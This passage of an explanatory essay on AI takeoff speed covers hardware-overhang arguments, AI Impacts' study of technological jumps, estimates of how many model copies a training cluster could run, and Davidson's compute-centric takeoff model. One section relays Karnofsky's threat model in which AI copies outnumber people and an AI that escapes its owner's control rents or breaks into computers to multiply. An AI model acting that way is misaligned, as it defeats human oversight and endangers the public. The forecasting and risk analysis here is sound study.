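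The comparison leaves out how long each round takes. In uranium, a round takes a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI improvement took a month, a process with k at 1.001 would take about 693 rounds, or 58 years, to double. For AI to run away within weeks of crossing the threshold, either k must climb well above 1 almost at once or the rounds must be very short.

Christiano instead described progress as a sum, x + y, where x is what human researchers contribute and y is what AI contributes. At first y is small, but it grows faster than x. AI overtakes people when y reaches x, so at that point it drives progress about as fast as people do. He asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it could do so in a year.

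Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to say when this happened. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. He also granted that a very fast takeoff would be likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet and didn't find one. Christiano expected Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its value every year. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much. His confident predictions were about what happens after AI crosses a threshold, which meant that few observations before a takeoff could count against him.

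### Jumps in other technologies

Christiano's argument relies on most technologies improving step by step. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined how often progress comes in sudden jumps instead. The researchers deliberately looked for such jumps, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each candidate, they chose something to measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures.

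AI Impacts expressed the size of a jump in years of previous progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took five, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of at least a hundred "large", and called a jump "robust" if the researchers judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

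They examined 38 trends and found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | What jumped | Years of previous progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | size of ships | about 400 |
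| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
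| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of all the progress in a trend. Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Some of the cases support Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping. Once their range was long enough, the transatlantic speed record jumped, because aeroplanes had already been getting faster for years. AI could likewise improve steadily at many skills and then suddenly become able to do a whole job when the last missing skill becomes good enough.

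Other findings favour Christiano. Jumps were most common in features that weren't a product's main purpose. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and its shells reached great heights only as a side effect. Even nuclear weapons, the clearest case of a technological leap, didn't obviously make explosive power cheaper at first. Grace found little evidence of jumps in value for money, which is what people compete hardest over.

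Neither of the two AI trends, accuracy at labelling images and the strength of chess programs, contained a jump worth more than ten years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, which came in 2008 and was worth four years.

The researchers sought out technologies likely to show sudden jumps, so their figure of 32% of trends with a large robust jump is at best an upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* independently found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 8%, and thought even that might be too high. The results also depend on how one extends the earlier trend. If ship size was following an accelerating curve, as the British navy's records suggest, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

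Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small in a field that is already moving fast. If the computing used to train AI were growing tenfold every year, a sudden 10,000-fold increase would equal only four years of progress and wouldn't count as a discontinuity. The whole takeoff in Davidson's model takes only about three years. AI Impacts' study is decent evidence that AI won't jump a century ahead, but a jump of three or four years would be enough to make takeoff sudden.

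### Chess on old computers

The oldest version of the surplus argument assumes that better software could get far more out of existing machines. Chess provides a way to test this assumption, because people have written chess programs since the 1950s and ratings measure their strength. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips to beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) examines how small a computer could have done the same with later software.

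Hippke used Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016. He imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could examine, and had it play 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level on 68 million instructions per second. A good desktop computer from 1994, with an Intel 486 processor, could run 70 million, so with the right program it could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer did.

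The largest gap between old and new software equaled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap was smaller on still older machines, because even an excellent program can do little with a very slow processor.

If AGI software appeared ten years late in this sense, its owner could run a few hundred copies where there might have been one. That surplus is substantial, but far short of a million copies. In chess, programmers found the improvement gradually while computers were also getting faster, so each year's program had only a small advantage over the previous year's.

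The 1994 programmers might not have been able to find it sooner, either. Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) offered prizes for experiments to separate software that is better in general from software that suits bigger machines. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tested older engines on modern hardware. He first matched a current Stockfish against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he could not tell how much weaker it was. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one, while a good PC had become only about eight times faster. He attributed 50% to 70% of the gain in playing strength to better software.

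It's hard to know how far this applies to AGI. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess programs improved unusually steadily, through many small tricks, and that in some other fields a single paper has cut the computing needed by twenty orders of magnitude. Modern neural networks, on the other hand, are harder to run on old hardware. Hippke found that a chess program built around one needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to play at the same level on an old PC, and some networks wouldn't fit in an old machine's memory. His tests also leave out the computing needed to train such a network, which the owner of a 1994 PC could not have afforded.

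### What scaling did to the surplus

Around 2020, AI development began to look much more like what Christiano had described. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released that year, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, released in 2019, and worked in much the same way. Yudkowsky thought that a wide range of abilities had seemed to appear suddenly between the two. Christiano replied that such models improve smoothly as developers enlarge them, and that early versions are too weak to be of much use.

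Scaling gives developers much less reason to leave hardware idle, because they can immediately use extra computers to train a better network. A company in a competitive industry will therefore train its best model on the largest cluster it can afford, then buy a larger one. By the time anyone reaches AGI this way, the leading developers will already be using the chips that were expected to sit idle until someone had the final insight.

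An insight that made training ten times more efficient could still let every large cluster of those chips do the work of one ten times its size. But developers would have to have overlooked such an insight despite spending billions of dollars on computing and looking hard for ways to use less of it. Many smaller improvements are more likely, and these produce fast, continuous progress rather than a jump.

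The cluster that trained the first AGI could run many copies of it after training, and scaling makes this newer kind of surplus larger. Christiano's argument is relevant here too. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* suggests that a group of weaker models might do AGI-level work together before any single model could. Each group would use more hardware than a single AGI would need later, so the cluster's owner could run fewer of these groups when human-level AI first arrived than copies of a single AGI later.

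Yudkowsky's best remaining objection was that even if companies had put a trillion dollars into AI, AGI could come from "a weird prototype off to one side" of all that spending. Plenty of companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of that size, with that much hardware, was trying to build anything like it. Similarly, someone might spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

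Christiano thought this unlikely, because he expected AGI to use much the same technology that companies were already selling. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* described one way it could happen. Language models soon stop improving when developers retrain them on the same data, whereas a mathematician can keep learning by doing mathematics. If someone got a model to learn reliably by itself, it might improve very quickly. The commenter didn't know whether this would take more computing, changes to the surrounding system or a different kind of AI.

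A new kind of AI that needed far less computing would bring back the old surplus, because companies could run it immediately on clusters they had built for other purposes. If its inventors owned only a small cluster, they could run few copies at first, but a large company that adopted the method could run a great many. Hippke warned that if AGI needed an unfamiliar type of hardware, existing chips would be useless and there would be no surplus until factories had produced enough of the new hardware. If it ran well on today's chips, the surplus could be far larger than it would have been in 2010, because companies have since filled data centres with them.

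## 2020 to 2024: how many copies a training cluster could run

Between 2020 and 2024, several writers estimated how many copies of a language model could run on the cluster that trained it. Their estimates differ enormously, but they all divide the compute used to train a model by the compute needed to run it.

### Deriving the count

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, a computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token. Both *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), use this figure.

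Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model. After the model makes a prediction, the computer works backwards through the parameters to find out how to adjust them. *CWM* (2025), a paper about a code-writing model, explains that this backward step takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, because the computer has to calculate corrections for both the parameters and the inputs they act on. Each training token therefore takes about 6P operations, and training on D tokens takes about 6PD.

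If the training lasted T seconds, the cluster performed 6PD/T operations per second. At the same rate, it can afterwards generate

(6PD / T) ÷ 2P = 3D / T

tokens per second. If each copy works at s tokens per second, the cluster can run

N = 3D / (T × s)

copies at once. P cancels because a model with more parameters costs more to run, but also took a proportionally more powerful cluster to train in the same time. Put another way, the cluster got through D/T tokens a second during training, and running the model costs a third as much per token, so the cluster can now get through three times as many.

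The number of copies grows with the size of the training run, but more slowly. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that developers get the best model for a given amount of computation by increasing parameters and data in roughly equal proportion. By one of its methods, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens and one with 10 billion on about 220 billion, which takes 110 times as much computation. Only the amount of data affects the number of copies, so a training run with a hundred times as much computation allows about ten times as many copies.

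This assumes that T stays the same. A developer who used ten times as many chips for ten times as long would also perform a hundred times the computation, but D and T would both rise tenfold, so the cluster could run no more copies than before.

### Cotra's report and Karnofsky's population

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated that such an AI would need about 10¹⁶ operations to do what a person does in one second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She also estimated that training it would take between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations if it resembled existing neural networks.

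Dividing the lower training figure by the compute needed to run the AI for one second gives 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years of work at human speed. The upper figure gives about 300 trillion years. Cotra's range is so wide because she didn't know how long the AI would have to act before its developers could tell whether it had done well. A model can learn to predict the next word from immediate feedback, but learning to run a research project might take feedback that arrives after months or years. Her formula for training compute multiplies the compute per second of running by the length of each such episode and by the number of episodes. The compute per second therefore cancels in the division, just as P does above, leaving the amount of experience the AI needs in training.

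Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky used these estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, to calculate how many copies of a human-level AI could run on the computation used to train it. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The training computation could then run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. That is over a thousand times the number of people who worked at Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

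Karnofsky's figure is a total amount of work, so the number of copies the cluster could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took four months, the cluster could run about a billion copies for the next four months. The total also depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second, the computation used in training would be enough to run only 3 million copies for a year.

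He wanted to show that AI could overpower humanity by outnumbering people, even without being superintelligent. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they already had. He thought that keeping AI to a small share of the world's computers would leave a different danger, which he described in Carl Shulman's words as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that escaped its owner's control could rent or break into enough machines to multiply.

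Cotra's forecast that this would happen around the 2050s now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year when the real figure was about 200%. Algorithms that let developers train AGI on less data also reduce D, so a cluster just large enough to train it in a given time could run fewer copies. Shrinking the model alone leaves the count unchanged, because it reduces the compute needed for training and for running each copy by the same factor.

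### GPT-4 and Llama 3

Davidson applied the calculation to a real model in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Scott Alexander had argued that because progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was steady, there would be about a decade between AI as capable as a human genius and AI that could destroy the world. Davidson replied that so many copies would be doing AI research that even continuous progress would be extremely fast.

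GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Outside researchers had estimated that it took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and Davidson assumed that this took four months, or about 10 million seconds, so the cluster must have performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If OpenAI had balanced parameters and data as DeepMind recommended, GPT-4 would need about 10¹² operations to generate each token, and the cluster could generate 3 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per copy, it could run 300,000 copies. The formula gives the same answer, since his assumptions imply about 10 trillion training tokens.

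He then supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and that GPT-6 would have ten times as much of both as GPT-5. The number of copies the training cluster could run would rise tenfold each time, to 3 million and then 30 million. These models were hypothetical and unrelated to the ones OpenAI later released under those names. If this GPT-6 were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions.

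*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 LessWrong post by devrandom, uses an even simpler calculation. Meta had just released Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and owned training clusters of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip could generate 2,000 tokens a second, a cluster could generate 48 million tokens a second, enough to run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each.

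Meta's description of the model provides a check on this. It gives 6.4 million chip-hours of training on over 15 trillion tokens. Each chip therefore processed about 650 tokens a second in training, and by the formula could generate three times as many, about 1,950. At that rate, the full cluster could run 1.17 million copies, very close to devrandom's figure.

But the estimate of a million copies is that high only because Llama 3 70B was a small model for such a large cluster. Its 6.4 million chip-hours of training would take only 11 days on 24,000 chips. Meta was also training a model with over 400 billion parameters, which would take about six times as long on the same data and cluster. By the formula, the cluster could therefore run only about 200,000 copies of that model.

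Meta had also trained its models on far more data than they would get under DeepMind's rule. Meta (2024) explained that a larger model can reach the same performance with less training, but that developers generally prefer smaller models because they need less computation to run. Under DeepMind's rule, the computation used to train Llama 3 70B would have gone to a model with roughly 200 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. Meta instead trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which roughly tripled the number of copies its cluster could run.

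Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3 was close to AGI, so these ratios may not hold for a model that is. devrandom argued that they might, because a person also takes in a lot of data while growing up. He estimated 10 million bits a second for 20 years, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits, compared with roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ for Llama 3's training text. This is weak evidence, because most of what a child sees is nearly the same from one moment to the next, and nobody knows whether an AI would learn as much from each bit as a child does.

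### Reading is faster than writing

The formula assumes that chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train it. Figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek can be used to test this assumption. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 55 days, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Each chip should then be able to process about 4,560 tokens a second when running the model, if the formula is right.

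*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that when serving customers, DeepSeek's chips each read new text at about 4,000 tokens a second, close to the formula's estimate, but wrote at only 1,850. A chip can read many tokens of a prompt at once, as it does in training, but a copy has to finish writing each token before it can start the next. The formula's estimate was therefore about two and a half times too high for copies that mostly write.

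Running each copy faster further reduces the number of copies a cluster can run. Chips are most efficient when they serve many copies together, but each copy then waits longer for its next token, as SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe. In tests that ran until May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* found that a newer chip running R1, which is the same size as V3, sustained 982 tokens a second when each user received 50. That is at most about 20 copies per chip, whereas the formula would give about 90 for DeepSeek's older chips.

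With the same speed per copy, the three models compare as follows:

| Model | Training tokens | Training time | Copies at 10 tokens a second, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as Davidson assumed | 10 trillion | 4 months | 300,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 55 days | 930,000 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 11 days, on 24,000 chips | 4.7 million |

Most of the difference comes from training time. GPT-4 took several times as much computation to train as either of the other models, but its cluster could run the fewest copies.

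### Memory, batches and long contexts

Running a copy also takes memory. Davidson acknowledged that OpenAI's cluster could not store 300,000 separate sets of GPT-4's parameters, but many copies can share one set.

They have to share for the sake of speed as well. Ege Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models what limits the speed and cost of running a model. To generate one token, chips have to fetch all the parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single copy. Operators therefore run copies in batches, fetching each parameter once and using it for every copy in the batch. In Erdil's simplest case, fetching and arithmetic take equal time when the number of copies in a batch is

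b = pC / 2B

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the chip's operations per second and B is the number of bytes it can read per second. For an H100 and two-byte parameters, b is about 300. With fewer copies, part of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes to waste.

An owner with a million identical copies can easily fill batches of 300, but this would be harder if the copies had different parameters. A commenter on devrandom's post argued that identical copies waste potential, because a model trained only on genetic data would predict genes better than one that also had to learn computer code. But each specialised version would need its own batches of 300, so 1.2 million copies could include at most about 4,000 versions at full efficiency.

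Each copy also has to store information about every token in its context, the text it is working with. Copies can't share this information, because each is working on something different. By Erdil's formula, Llama 3 70B stores about a third of a megabyte per token, so a full context of about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words, takes 2.7 gigabytes. devrandom's count puts 50 copies on each chip. Their full contexts would take about 134 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80. If every eight chips also hold one set of parameters, the cluster has room for about 560,000 copies with full contexts, less than half of devrandom's figure.

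A researcher's work could easily require a much longer context. If Llama 3 had accepted 100,000 tokens, each copy would have needed about 33 gigabytes of memory, and the cluster could have held only about 45,000 copies. The chips could still have generated about 40 tokens a second for each copy, since an H100 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds. Long contexts also take more arithmetic. In a model of this shape, comparing each new token with the earlier ones doubles the operations per token once the context reaches about 53,000 tokens.

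Designers can reduce the memory a context takes. Erdil describes how DeepSeek does this by heavily compressing the stored information, which means comparing tokens takes about four times as much arithmetic. The limit long contexts place on the number of copies is therefore not fixed, but a count that ignores long contexts can easily be more than ten times too high.

An owner also can't always trade many copies for fewer, faster ones. Davidson suggested that instead of 10 million AIs thinking at human speed, OpenAI might run 100,000 thinking a hundred times faster. Splitting a model across more chips speeds up each copy at first, but the chips have to exchange results several times per layer, and eventually the time spent waiting outweighs the gain. Erdil calculated that on H100s a copy of Llama 3 70B could reach at most 234 tokens a second, using 26 chips. A copy of GPT-4 could reach at most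 56, using 173 chips, which is less than six times Davidson's figure for human speed.

Larger models are slower still. Erdil found that the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Davidson's hypothetical GPT-6, with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-4, would then generate fewer than six tokens a second on the same chips, so even matching his figure for human speed would require better hardware or a more efficient design. Such hardware exists for small models. devrandom pointed to a specialised chip made by the company Groq that could run a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens a second.

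### How much work one copy does

All these counts depend on a guess about s, the speed at which a copy does as much as a person. Cotra thought an AI could work at human speed by running between 0.1 and 10 steps a second, each producing about one token. People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4, and type slightly more than 1, and their fastest reactions take about a tenth of a second. Davidson used 10 steps a second, the top of Cotra's range, and devrandom used 40.

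But how fast people talk is a poor guide to how many tokens an AI needs to solve a problem. Davidson dealt with this by calling an AI "expert-human level" only if each token it produced was as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. An AI that matched experts by thinking for much longer, or by combining many weaker copies, would not qualify. Developers have since built models that think at length before answering, and later estimates of the number of copies have had to allow for this.

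A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as most employees. As devrandom pointed out, an improvement to one copy can also spread to all the others because they have the same parameters. But the copies would share the same blind spots too, and how much a large number of them could achieve together is a separate question.

The owner would also have to choose to use the copies for AI research. A commenter on devrandom's post questioned whether a few million AGIs could outcompete 8 billion people. Devrandom answered that most people are busy keeping civilisation running, while the copies could concentrate on AI research. Someone then asked why the copies would do that if other work paid better, and why far more people weren't already doing AI research if it was the most valuable thing the copies could do. One possible answer is that few people can do AI research, however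 well it pays. The relevant comparison for the speed of AI progress is with the few hundred researchers Davidson credited OpenAI with, and 1.2 million copies would be thousands of times as many.

That advantage could be much smaller. Suppose Meta's cluster ran 45,000 copies with long contexts, each writing 40 tokens a second, and matching one researcher took 1,000 tokens a second (a hundred times what Davidson assumed). The cluster would do the work of about 1,800 researchers.

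## 2023: a model of takeoff based on computing power

Counting the copies that a cluster could run shows roughly how much AI labour would be available once AGI exists, but it leaves out the work of earlier AI systems. These weaker systems might already be doing half the work of AI research by the time anyone trains AGI, and the field would then be moving much faster than with human researchers alone. Davidson's 2023 report simulates this process with the Full Takeoff Model, which the research group Epoch AI programmed. The model combines Cotra's estimates of the computation needed to train AGI with standard economic equations for how research spending produces technical progress.

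### How the feedback works

The model measures AI progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" means the efficiency of training algorithms. Doubling that efficiency has the same effect as using a bigger cluster to run twice as many operations. Davidson measures computing power by the number of operations that would be needed with 2020 algorithms.

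Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's central case, training an AI that can do 20% of them takes 10³² operations, and training AGI takes 10³⁶. A task counts only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Because Davidson measures takeoff from 20% automation to full automation, the simulation also checks that there are enough chips to run copies of the AI.

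Each newly automated task raises effective compute again, because AI helps design better chips and algorithms and a richer world can spend more on training. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's value when it can automate about 6% of tasks. World spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

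But discoveries get harder to find, which works against all this. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced about five doublings of operations per dollar. For software, he estimated only 1.25 doublings, and he called the spending data behind that estimate shaky. The software figure is an early estimate of r, the returns to research effort, and later models with fixed hardware depend heavily on r.

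### What partial automation is worth

If AI takes over a share x of research tasks and does as much of each as people did, the human researchers can move to the remaining tasks. Those tasks then get 1/(1 − x) times as much work as before, so research output rises by the same factor. For example, automating half the tasks doubles research output.

Running many more copies helps further, because AI can then do far more of its own tasks than people ever did. The tasks that still need people limit this gain. Davidson's best guess about the strength of the bottleneck implies that even unlimited copies could multiply output by at most

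1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks would therefore multiply research output by between 1.25 and 2. Automating half would multiply it by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to about 60. He acknowledges that the evidence for the exponent is weak. The full simulation also includes work that neither people nor AI can do by thinking. Chip research needs equipment, and software research needs computing power for experiments.

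### The effective compute gap

The effective compute gap, which Davidson calls the "effective FLOP gap", is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is 10,000, the ratio of 10³⁶ to 10³² operations, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

The gap's upper limit is based on existing AI. Davidson doubted that a training run of about 10²⁷ operations, 300 times larger than the biggest at the time, would be enough for AI to do 20% of tasks. If he was right and AGI takes 10³⁶ operations, then AGI needs less than a billion times as much training computation as AI that can do 20% of tasks.

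Progress in language models suggests that the gap is fairly wide. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two more increases of that size, or about 100,000 times as much computation. The gap could be wider still if AI can learn the easy tasks from feedback that arrives within seconds but can learn the rest only from feedback that takes months to arrive.

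Human brains suggest a much narrower gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. If that relationship held far beyond the range of human brains, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which seems enough to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. Training a neural network ten times larger takes roughly 100 times as much computation. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI can be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others. Davidson notes that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, which was mostly in farming, with methods that were far from able to automate the rest.

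Another, practical reason to expect a narrow gap is that it's hard to hand over a fifth of someone's job to an AI without reorganising the other four fifths. An AI good enough to make the reorganisation worthwhile within a year may be nearly good enough to do the whole job.

A narrower gap shortens takeoff more than proportionally, because developers can quickly gain about a factor of ten by moving more of the world's existing chips into one training run. That is one of the two factors of ten in a 100-fold gap, but only one of the four in a 10,000-fold gap. Davidson estimated that, with human effort alone, crossing the narrower gap would take two to three years and the wider one about eight.

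### A simplified run

Those eight years amount to about two years for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose that AI does 20% of research tasks at the start, that each tenfold increase adds another 20%, and that the copies only match the people they replace. Progress then speeds up by 1/(1 − x):

| Tenfold increase | Share of research done by AI at its start | Speed compared with people alone | Time |
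|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 years |
| Second | 40% | 1.67 times | 1.2 years |
| Third | 60% | 2.5 times | 0.8 years |
| Fourth | 80% | 5 times | 0.4 years |

Takeoff lasts four years instead of eight. This could be too short, because the example assumes that automation speeds up spending as much as research and ignores that discoveries get harder. It could also be too long, because the example leaves out any benefit from running more AI copies than there were people.

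Davidson's simulation includes all of these effects. In his central case, takeoff takes about 12 years without automation and about five with it. The 12-year figure is longer than the eight-year estimate because the simulation adds bottlenecks which that estimate ignored.

### Results and what they depend on

He then ran the simulation 10,000 times with parameters drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff fell to about three years. One reason is that he rejected combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which reduced the median gap to about 2,000. The other is that in many runs, AI research was easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI was already speeding up research considerably when takeoff began.

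| Tasks counted, and typical computation to train AGI | Fastest tenth of runs | Median | Slowest tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, about 10³⁶ operations | under 0.8 years | 2.9 years | over 12.5 years |
| Software and chip research only, about 10³⁶ | under 1.6 years | 4.3 years | over 14.6 years |
| Whole economy, about 10³¹ | under 0.5 years | 1.7 years | over 6.1 years |

All these figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Davidson adjusted them by judgement, lengthening takeoff by about 30% for delays in putting AI to use and adding some chance of a sudden jump. If progress is continuous, he gave about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five. Allowing for jumps, he raised the chance of a takeoff of less than a year to about 25%. He warned that his probabilities were still changing a lot.

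The amount of computation needed to train AGI affects the result most. If AGI takes less computation to train, the gap can't be as wide, because it has to fit between today's AI and AGI. Developers would also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so they could increase that share quickly. Davidson ranks the width of the gap second, the efficiency research loses when more researchers work in parallel third, and the returns to software research fourth.

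Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, divide the size of the gap by the speed of crossing it to show how sensitive the forecast is to guesses about each. A gap of 3.5 factors of ten, crossed at 1.3 factors a year, takes about three years, which is the median forecast. In his fast case, a gap of one factor crossed at two a year takes six months. In his slow case, a gap of eight factors crossed at half a factor a year takes 16 years.

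### What happens to the hardware surplus

In the older argument, a field with thousands of human researchers gains millions of AI colleagues on the day AGI arrives. In this model, AI takes over research task by task, and progress is already extremely fast before it can do everything. Davidson reports how long three quantities take to double at different times before full automation, using the median across simulations:

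| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Software efficiency | Operations per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

The simulated growth in world output is almost certainly too fast, because the simulation assumes that people use AI for a task as soon as it is capable enough. The assumption is more reasonable for AI research, where a company can use its own models without waiting for customers or regulators.

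If training AGI takes 10³⁶ operations and running it takes 10¹⁶ a second, a cluster that finished training in four months could then run about 10 trillion copies. Developers could use part of this surplus long before AGI existed, by running huge numbers of slightly weaker AIs to make up for what each one lacked. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought such methods could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and bring automation forward by about five years.

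The tasks that still need people determine how evenly partial automation spreads the effect of the surplus. When AI does 90% of research tasks, the formulas above allow a speed-up of 10 to 1,000 times. If the real figure is close to 10, most of the extra copies can contribute little until AI can do the last tasks, so much of the surplus still takes effect late and quickly. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which reruns the model with newer figures, shows a similar pattern. The pace of progress hardly changes until AI does more than 80% of AI research. The two years around full automation then bring more progress than the previous decade, and about three quarters of that progress comes in the year after full automation.

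If AI labour arrives gradually, people therefore get some warning, but they could easily underestimate it. Someone who watched AI go from doing 20% of research tasks to 50%, and saw only a modest acceleration, would have little reason from that alone to expect the next few steps to be so much faster.

### Criticisms and replies

The model reduces an AI's ability to one number, but two AIs trained with equal effective compute could differ greatly because one had better data. *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch AI model built on the same framework, shares this problem. According to its documentation, better algorithms may also help large training runs more than small ones, or the reverse. Davidson agrees that leaving out data is a serious limitation. The need for good data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly AI developers can produce more of it.

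He did allow for AI having uneven abilities, which is largely why he chose a gap as wide as 10,000. A simpler model in which AI improves equally at everything gave a takeoff of only six months to two years.

The estimate of 10³⁶ operations comes from Cotra's comparisons with the brain and with evolution, including one with all the computation in the brains of every animal that ever lived. Many people found these comparisons arbitrary. Astral Codex Ten argues that the strangest ones mattered little, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible comparison, with a human brain that must plan over hours or days, barely changes her forecast. This supports the average, but an error of a few factors of ten would still change Davidson's takeoff estimate a good deal, as his results for 10³¹ show.

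The model also assumes that automation follows a smooth curve set by two numbers, the computation needed for AGI and the gap. Suppose someone decides that AGI needs 10³⁹ operations instead of 10³⁶, but still thinks that 20% of tasks need 10³². The curve stretches in both directions, so automating 5% of tasks takes about 12 times less computation, and the surge of investment comes about two and a half years sooner. Making the hardest tasks harder shouldn't make the easy ones easier. According to Crox, Davidson chose the curve partly so that the model could handle gaps of different sizes, and expected the real one to look different. Crox tried a more even curve and found that it made little difference to the date of full automation.

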